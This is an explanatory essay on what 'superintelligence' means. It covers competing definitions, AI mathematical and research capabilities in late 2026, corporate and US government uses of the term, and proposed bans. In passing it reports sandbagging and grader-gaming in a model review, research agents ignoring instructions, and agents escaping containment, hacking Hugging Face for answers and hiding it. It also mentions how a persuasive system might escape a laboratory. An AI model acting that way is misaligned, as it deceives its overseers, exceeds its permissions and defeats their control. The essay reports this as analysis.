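Suppose a city wants a new hospital and has a thousand AI services, each far better than any human at one profession. One service can draw the plans, another can set the budget and a third can forecast how many patients will come. Someone or something must still divide up the work, notice that the plans exceed the budget, and decide what to give up. If another service does this better than any human manager, the collection outperforms people at the whole project and has a good claim to be a superintelligence, even though no part of it has goals that outlast the job. If people do the coordinating, the superhuman performance belongs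 to the people and services together, and the services alone might do worse than humans at every project that combines several professions.

Bostrom's definition doesn't require an agent, so what Drexler describes is another way to meet it. His argument is much more damaging to claims about what a superintelligence would want. A warning that it would resist being switched off assumes it has lasting goals, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Conversely, a company that sells only limited services could be selling parts of a superintelligence.

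### Does the term confuse ability with power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the debate about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, but technology and institutions have given people vastly more power. They conclude that a machine can become more capable without a similar gain in power, and that society can control how much power AI systems receive.

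Bostrom's definition avoids the confusion, since Summit would meet it even in its locked laboratory, just as a brilliant strategist would keep their skill in prison.

The separation is incomplete, though, because skill in some of the domains of interest helps a system gain power. A system that greatly exceeded humans at persuasion, planning and finding flaws in software would be unusually good at escaping the laboratory or convincing its owners to act on its advice. A system could also have influence without escaping. If Summit's owners always followed its advice on which companies to buy, Summit would be making decisions about a large part of the economy while still confined.

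Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a system could be a superintelligence without going on to control the world. Whether it would also depends on what access it has, what it tries to do and who could stop it. Arguments that use the word often make the mistake of leaving these factors out, but they can be corrected without changing the concept.

### How much room is there above the human level?

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also object that few important tasks are like chess, where machines far surpassed people because human calculation is slow and error-prone. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Much of the error in a forecast comes from chance, so more intelligence cannot remove it.

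A superintelligence could not "greatly exceed" a good forecaster at predicting a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows the coin perfectly and says 60% every time will average 0.24, while one who says 55% will average 0.2425. A superintelligence could therefore improve on the second forecaster's score by only about 1%.

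If enough domains were like the coin, nothing could meet Bostrom's definition. Suppose there were 20 domains and humans were already close to the best possible performance in five of them. Even a perfect machine would then greatly exceed humans in only the other 15. Yudkowsky's wording works better here because it counts perfect performance even where the margin over humans is small. Bostrom's definition needs a similar exception.

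Low ceilings are harder to find than the coin example suggests, because the room for improvement depends on how broadly the task is described. Yudkowsky observes that a superintelligence intent on winning a real game of tic-tac-toe could sabotage its opponent away from the board. Similarly, a machine might be only slightly better than people at forecasting one election but still make a million good forecasts in the time a team takes to make one. That would satisfy the speed form of superintelligence without any gain in quality.

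Experts also misjudge the limits of what AI can do. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim that helps describe how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a set of prize problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

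One proof does not show that there is much room above the human level. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has an unfinished draft proof of about 900 pages that he wrote without AI. If it turns out to be right, people were close to solving the problem themselves and the machine's advantage was mainly speed. Still, the case is a reason to distrust confident claims that there is either much or little room above the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are specific enough to test, and testing them is a better way to settle the matter than arguing about intelligence in general.

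### Could any test settle the question?

A more technical objection comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the theorem to the property of displaying superintelligence and conclude that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

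In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes this. Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, which depend on a program's inputs and outputs, and not syntactic ones, which also depend on how the program turns inputs into outputs. The number of internal states, for example, is a syntactic property, and a checker can count them.

Fox thinks intelligence is syntactic because it depends on time. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, its answers might have been just as good, but people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent. If speed is part of intelligence, Rice's theorem does not apply. That doesn't prove that a general test exists, because some syntactic properties are undecidable too. Fox concludes that the question remains open until someone gives a complete formal definition of intelligence.

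Bostrom's speed superintelligence is a clearer example of Fox's point than ChatGPT is. Given the same inputs, a brain emulation running at human speed and the same emulation running a million times faster produce the same outputs, but only the fast one is a superintelligence. So at least this form of superintelligence cannot be a property of inputs and outputs alone.

Even if Alfonseca and colleagues were right, their result would rule out only a program that could inspect the code of any machine and always give the correct verdict. It would not prevent people from reaching a correct verdict about a particular machine, as Fox also explains, or from testing one. Testers can give a machine a thousand problems, allow an hour for each, and have their results within a thousand hours.

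A test cannot guarantee how a machine will do on problems the testers left out. The same limit applies to surgeons and pilots, and nobody concludes that their competence is unknowable. A more serious difficulty is that a machine may behave differently when it is being tested. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, his review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz warns of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and finds Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Either behavior would make test scores misleading.

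### What the systems of late 2026 can and cannot do

The best AI systems of late 2026 are a good test of the concept because their abilities are so uneven. They are strongest in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls frontier systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. In the few months before the post appeared in December, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of such problems.

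The Riemann proof is the most famous of these results. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day.

Alpöge and Claude found the proof together. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he proposed combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided the work to a promising version of the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because Alpöge chose the direction and Claude did most of the work that followed, the proof is stronger evidence that Claude can solve a problem than that it can choose an approach.

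*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and, in October, published results on 372 of them. The model completely solved 234 of these (63%) and solved special cases of another 27%. The complete solutions cover about 6% of the problems it attempted, but no mathematician has solved anything like 234 major open problems. Definitions of superintelligence compare machines with people, so a model can fail to completely solve 94% of such problems and still be strongly superhuman.

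Models have done poorly, however, at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. It kept 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher had rated one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale, then asked models which proposal was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. Almost every model's score was within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could explain it.

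TASTE has only 92 pairs, so each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points and the test cannot rank the models reliably. It also treats the researchers' preferences as correct. A machine with much better judgement than the researchers would often disagree with them and get a low score, so the test could never identify a superhuman judge of research.

Other evidence makes that flattering explanation unlikely. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with papers that human researchers later published. Experts who did not know which were which judged that the AI proposals fell furthest behind the papers in their chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that those ideas were weak rather than overlooked.

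A trial of whole research projects supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes giving agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor data. They also spent less than half of the budget and ignored explicit instructions about how to use their time. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the unspent budget and ignored instructions do not depend on their judgment.

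OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers more ordinary work. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI does not give a success rate for people, but its researchers must complete most of these tasks eventually, since the company depends on this work.

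Yudkowsky offers an explanation for why the same models are so good at one kind of work and so poor at another. In a comment on the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A computer can check a proof and the model can learn from the result, but checking a research proposal requires doing the research. OpenAI's figures only partly fit this explanation. Software is easier to test than communication, yet the agents did far worse at writing software for running models than at communication. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, or success at real engineering may depend on things that tests don't measure.

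### Which definitions do these systems meet?

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain (Yudkowsky) | No | A single clear failure is enough |
| Much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field (Bostrom, 1998) | No | Fails at research judgement, and "general wisdom" is a named field |
| Greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest (Bostrom, 2014) | No | The failures affect economically and strategically important domains |
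| Outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks (Genewein and colleagues' ASI) | No | Agents do not yet match individual researchers |
| Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) | No | Trails experienced researchers at judging proposals |
| Can do all of an AI company's research (Superhuman AI Researcher) | No | Agents fail at most of the longer tasks |
| Matches the median human on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues' AGI) | Undecided | The tests compare AI with specialists |
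| A "mathematical superintelligence", in Bostrom's restricted sense | Arguably yes | Depends on what mathematics includes |
| Has an effect comparable to the industrial revolution (transformative AI) | Undecided | The tests measure ability, not effects |

Whether current systems are AGI in Genewein and colleagues' sense is undecided, because the most discouraging results come from demanding comparisons. TASTE compares models with experienced safety researchers. The median adult would probably do no better than chance, so a model that scores near chance may still match the median human at this task. Answering the question would require comparing models with ordinary people on everyday tasks. Planning a wedding is closer to that kind of task, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could struggle with it even if it could solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

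Restricting the label to mathematics raises the problem of counting domains again. If mathematics means solving problems that someone has already stated, the best systems greatly exceed any individual mathematician. If it also includes deciding which problems matter and finding a promising approach, the record is less clear, because people chose the problems and Alpöge supplied the opening idea for the Riemann proof. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's review, makes the modest version of the claim, that Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". Mowshowitz agrees about the intelligence but finds the model very low in wisdom and poor at working out what a user wants.

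Research judgement involves choosing a direction, noticing that it has failed and using the available resources. Lawyers preparing long cases, engineers and generals need these skills too. Current systems are weak in them, which reduces their performance in every domain where the work is long and nobody has stated the problem in advance. They therefore fall short of Bostrom's 2014 definition under any reasonable way of counting, even if a defender follows the owners in the earlier example and calls research judgement the one permitted exception among twenty domains.

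## What do companies, campaigners and governments mean by the word?

As of late 2026, no AI system meets Bostrom's 2014 definition, yet the US government now officially calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Campaigners want to prohibit superintelligence, two members of Congress have written a bill to do so, and several companies say they are building it. Some of these companies give a threshold for it, others describe a product they hope to sell, and a few have never explained the word.

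### The campaign for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people have signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from both left and right.

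The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. One signatory repeated this wording in Asia Times. This description resembles Bostrom's definition, with some differences.

In chapter 2, Bostrom compares a superintelligence with "humans", which could mean typical humans. "All humans" excludes a system that is merely better than average, but it could mean either each human separately or all of them working together. A machine that could write a better operating system than any single programmer, but not a better one than a team of several thousand, would outperform all humans only in the first sense. The second sense is close to Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI, but most readers would probably assume the first.

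"Essentially all" means much the same as Bostrom's "virtually all", but he applies his phrase to "domains of interest" and the institute applies its to "cognitive tasks". Tasks are smaller and far more numerous than domains, and the institute's wording doesn't exclude trivial ones. No machine can significantly outperform a careful adult at counting ten coins, so "essentially all" must allow for many such exceptions. But the word "cognitive" excludes dancing a mazurka, which Bostrom had to treat as an exception.

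The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, defines superintelligence more weakly than the statement does, as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. It also omits the statement's "significantly". A system slightly better than everyone at 60% of tasks, and worse than a schoolchild at the rest, would meet the press release's definition but not the statement's. The press release adds that leading experts believe such systems are less than ten years away. That forecast is for the weaker definition, and systems that meet the statement's definition could take longer.

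The institute released a poll of Americans at the same time. In it, 64% said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised the results as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to count everyone who did not choose the status quo, not only the 64% who wanted a delay.

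### What the companies say they are building

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He did not say exactly what he meant by the word, as 444's *Zuckerberg* (2025) points out. Other companies were concentrating on productivity and automating all valuable work, he wrote, while Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He used the same phrase when Meta announced its quarterly results, according to Digital Journal.

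The word "personal" in "personal superintelligence" specifies who would have the technology but not how capable it would be. By October 2026 Zuckerberg was applying the phrase to Muse, Meta's existing AI assistant. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* quotes him as saying "Muse is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone", which could mean that Muse is already a superintelligence or that later versions will be.

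Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, uses the word very differently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a recent warning in which Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over either "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang treats the process of self-improvement and the level of capability as separate dangers, which is clearer than most public use. He does not say what "1000x" measures, but any plausible reading is far above Bostrom's threshold. Zuckerberg presumably does not intend to give everyone a personal superintelligence that humanity could not control, so he must mean something different by the word.

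OpenAI defines superintelligence relative to AGI, another term without a precise definition. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 post by its leaders, describes superintelligence as future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. This sets a rough threshold above AGI, but "dramatically" is no more exact than Bostrom's "greatly".

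Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He meant very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within set limits and tends to specialise in particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. These requirements concern purpose and design. Under Bostrom's usage, a specialised medical system would count as a superintelligence only if the field were named, as in "engineering superintelligence". Suleyman's requirement that the system serve people would exclude Bostrom's paperclip maker, however capable it became.

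Safe Superintelligence Inc., which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, announced that its one goal and one product was a safe superintelligence. Its launch statement gave no test for recognising one. This omission matters more for this company than for the others, because it said it would not be distracted by other products and has no earlier milestone by which outsiders could judge its progress.

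SpaceX, which owns the company behind the chatbot Grok, uses the term as the name of a business division. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips* reports that the "Super Intelligence (SI)" segment earned $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the Starlink satellite business. The segment runs Grok and also rents out computing capacity, so its revenue would include payments from a customer who used the computers to forecast the weather.

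| Who | Phrase | Threshold stated? | Aim stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, statement | Superintelligence | Yes: all humans, essentially all cognitive tasks | No, it wants a prohibition |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Personal superintelligence | No | Yes: an assistant for everyone |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Superintelligence | Partly: dramatically above AGI | Yes: to govern it safely |
| Microsoft (Suleyman) | Humanist superintelligence | No | Yes: specialised AI that serves people |
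| Safe Superintelligence Inc. | Safe superintelligence | No | Yes: its only product |
| SpaceX | Super Intelligence (SI) | No | No, it names a division |

None of the companies includes self-improvement in the meaning of "superintelligence". Zuckerberg comes closest. He mentioned self-improving systems just before saying that superintelligence was in sight, but he presented them as a sign of progress towards it.

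### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

President Trump began promoting the new name a week before he signed his executive order of 29 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms where the policy applies. Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants, and the order cannot change the wording of statutes.

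The order's definition of Super Intelligence doesn't match its reasons for using the name. Trump justifies the name by saying that the abilities of "today's frontier systems" far exceed what anyone envisioned when the field got its name 70 years ago. But the order reuses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*), which sets no minimum level of ability. An email program that learns to predict which messages are spam would probably qualify, even though it is far from the frontier.

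Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition that does reflect frontier abilities. In the proposal, the adviser has to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, and list the changes that other statutes would need. The definition could matter much more than the name. If Congress adopted one that only frontier systems met, and put it into every law that now mentions artificial intelligence, those laws would stop covering the spam filter and perhaps simple programs that score loan applications. If the new definition kept the old scope, only the name would change. The 60 days ended on 28 November. Giella, writing on 6 December, still gives the borrowed definition.

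### The case for the new name and the case against it

Supporters of the new term argue that the old one undersells the technology. The White House objects, in a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, that "artificial intelligence" implies merely imitating or automating human intelligence. Guy Zidkia, chief executive of the company mylo AI, told Giella that the new term reflects the industry's shift, already under way, from specialised algorithms to more versatile systems.

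The first argument has some merit. When Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge found their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Claude was doing more than imitating mathematicians. But "artificial" can also mean made by people, as in an artificial lake, which holds real water. Replacing a name that describes the intelligence's origin with one that describes its level adds a claim about ability to every system the statute covers, including those for which nobody would defend it.

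Zidkia's argument supports using "superintelligence" as a name for what AI may become. He defines it as intelligence that surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field, which is close to Bostrom's 1998 wording. Using the word for present systems treats progress toward that level as if they had already reached it.

Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, told the BBC that the term exaggerates what current AI can do. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it "just marketing" and said that developers have a strong incentive to use a grander name. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* reports both remarks. Hindustan Times likewise describes the change of name as an attempt to improve AI's public image, at a time when 73% of people in one poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

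Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) raises the more practical problem that researchers already use the word for something else. An official who wants to warn of machines far beyond the human level now has no separate official term for them. For example, recent guidance from the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force is about how companies comply with rules on AI in general, though a reader might expect the task force to deal with machines far beyond the human level.

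Lawyers also expect problems because documents outside the federal government still refer to AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* notes that the new term could diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. California Governor Gavin Newsom has already ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. A company that supplies both governments may have to use different terms for the same product.

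Federal agencies have mostly complied, according to Giella, but not consistently. A State Department web page calls Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, a flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. When the Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, half of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their descriptions. Some of these uses are in project names or acronyms, which are awkward to change.

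Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would not follow the order. He wrote that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that has reached, or is close to, the high bar of superintelligence. The term would then distinguish AI systems by capability again, although "close to" would let it cover systems that fall short of the bar.

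### Who changed their vocabulary

About a month after the order, large technology companies held their third-quarter earnings calls. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, citing CNBC, says Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, replaced "AI" with "super intelligence". The chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI".

The order cannot fully explain Zuckerberg's choice, because he had already been promising personal superintelligence for more than a year. It is more likely to have influenced Musk. The industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, but SpaceX's division uses the two capitalised words and the abbreviation that Trump prescribed. Tom's Hardware reports that Musk had also used the term in Trump's presence around the time of the signing. Microsoft uses both terms. Suleyman has a theory of humanist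 superintelligence, while his chief executive still talks to investors about AI.

Tom's Guide raises the concern that the label could affect how people use chatbots. Someone who believes an assistant is superintelligent may check its answers less carefully or let it act without supervision. The article offers no evidence that this has happened, but the concern is reasonable, since the word implies that the system knows better than its user. The label could also confuse investors, because "We are investing in superintelligence" could describe research towards a system that does not exist or the purchase of more computers to run one that does.

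### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

While Trump was renaming AI, two of his opponents, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, were trying to outlaw superintelligence in something closer to the older sense. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes the bill's purpose as stopping "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. One of the lawmakers' examples was an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

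The sponsors' summary has two alternative definitions. One covers AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is far below Bostrom's threshold because "match" requires no margin, "human" could mean an average person, and "a broad range" could be much less than virtually all. Three weeks later, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported the bill's definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. The difference determines whether a machine exactly as capable as a person would be legal.

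The other definition concerns the ability to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government, and does not require a broad range of abilities. A system that excelled at designing viruses or breaking into military networks might meet it even if it were useless at everything else.

The bill also covers systems below both thresholds. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would ban "precursor" traits, meaning anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it names six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the developer's own company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers.

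Reason's main objection is that existing models already have these traits. The sponsors agree about the facts, and said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that account, the leading companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which may or may not count as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualification.

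It is unclear whether "automate" means automating the whole research process or only parts of it. AI agents at OpenAI complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people give them, so they automate parts of the process, but they can't run all of it. No current model would qualify if a court required full automation, which would take something like the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher. If the court accepted partial automation, it might also have to include a simple program that restarts failed experiments overnight.

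Sanders and Casar could reply that they want to reach current systems, since the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some people who build these systems support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". The pause would be temporary and the ban on superintelligence permanent, so it matters which applies to a given model. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A developer might therefore be able to keep a model with a precursor trait by removing the trait, but a model that met the main definition would be destroyed.

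Unclear boundaries are more worrying in a criminal law than in a campaign statement. Under the bill, people could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer who took a risk on the meaning of "automate" and got it wrong could be prosecuted. The Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

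### Casar's narrower ban

On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released five days later, he proposed a "skinny bill" only on this subject as a priority for the next Congress, and thought some Republicans might support it. He said the bill would not allow RSI to go "unabated" until there was better control of the situation. That sounds more like a conditional restriction than a permanent ban.

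When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the larger bill. But Reason found that the bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Casar would have to choose which meaning the ban covers. The meanings range from any use of AI to improve AI, which every leading company does daily, to an AI system designing its successor with no human help, which Anthropic said in June had not yet happened.

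The larger bill comes closest to a definition in its first precursor trait, which is the capacity to automate AI research. Summit, the imaginary system that surpasses every human organisation, almost certainly has that capacity, although its owners have never let it try. The precursor rule would make Summit illegal, whereas a ban on the activity would allow it as long as its owners kept it away from AI research. A skinny bill that borrowed the existing wording would therefore regulate ability in one field rather than a process.

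### Regulating a level and regulating a process

The table applies five possible rules to Summit, to Ladder (the weak programming agent that rewrites itself every night) and to the leading models of late 2026.

| What the rule forbids | Summit | Ladder | Leading models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks (Future of Life Institute) | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |
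| AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks (Sanders and Casar) | Caught | Not yet caught | Arguably caught |
| AI with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research (precursor trait) | Caught | Arguably caught | Caught, on the sponsors' account |
| Letting AI design its successor with no human help (strict ban on the process) | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
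| Using AI to improve AI (loose ban on the process) | Not caught | Caught | Caught |

A rule based on a system's level of ability addresses what people fear, which is a machine they cannot match. Testers can apply it without knowing how the system was built, but only once the system is finished. A company cannot measure a model's abilities before training it, so if the law forbids development as well as deployment, the company may have broken the law by the time it gets the test results. The bill's phrases "could lead to" and "can easily be modified" make the rule apply earlier, but applying them requires predicting what a system could do instead of measuring what it can do.

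An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, would have approached this problem by gathering evidence first. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would create a government testing programme that would, among other things, help Congress determine whether controlled AI systems could reach artificial superintelligence or escape human oversight. The results might show where a workable threshold lies, though the programme would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

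A rule about process can apply earlier, while the systems are still weak. Inspectors could ask who chooses the experiments, who approves changes to the next model, and how much of the company's computing power its AI agents use. They would not have to decide what counts as a cognitive task, but they would need access to the company's internal records, and even good access may not give a clear answer. If the law allowed the pace of improvement to at most double, METR's range for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3 times, would not show whether the company had complied.

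Developers could also find ways around each kind of rule. A developer could avoid a threshold for breadth by selling twenty models that are each capable in only one field and leaving customers to combine them. The bill's second definition and its precursor traits serve partly to protect against this, and against narrow systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A company could avoid a strict ban on autonomous self-improvement by having an employee approve every step, even if the employee understood little of what they were approving. It could also improve its models quickly by spending more on computing power, which the ban did not mention.

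Rules based on level and rules based on process also lead to different mistakes. A low capability threshold would cover ordinary assistants that help with many kinds of work about as well as a person does. A loosely defined ban on self-improvement would cover Ladder, a game-playing program that learns from matches against itself, and most academic research on self-refinement, including methods that stop working after a few rounds. None of these is close to surpassing humanity. A strictly defined ban would allow them all, but it would also allow engineers to build Summit by hand.

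A third option is to regulate something visible in advance. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), dated 24 March 2026, quotes the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition among its reasons and proposes a moratorium on building AI data centers. Inspectors can find a data center before anyone switches it on, without defining superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. But they can tell little from the building about what will run inside it, so a moratorium could stop a center meant for translation or medical imaging. It also would not stop a company that found a way to get much better models out of the computers it already had.
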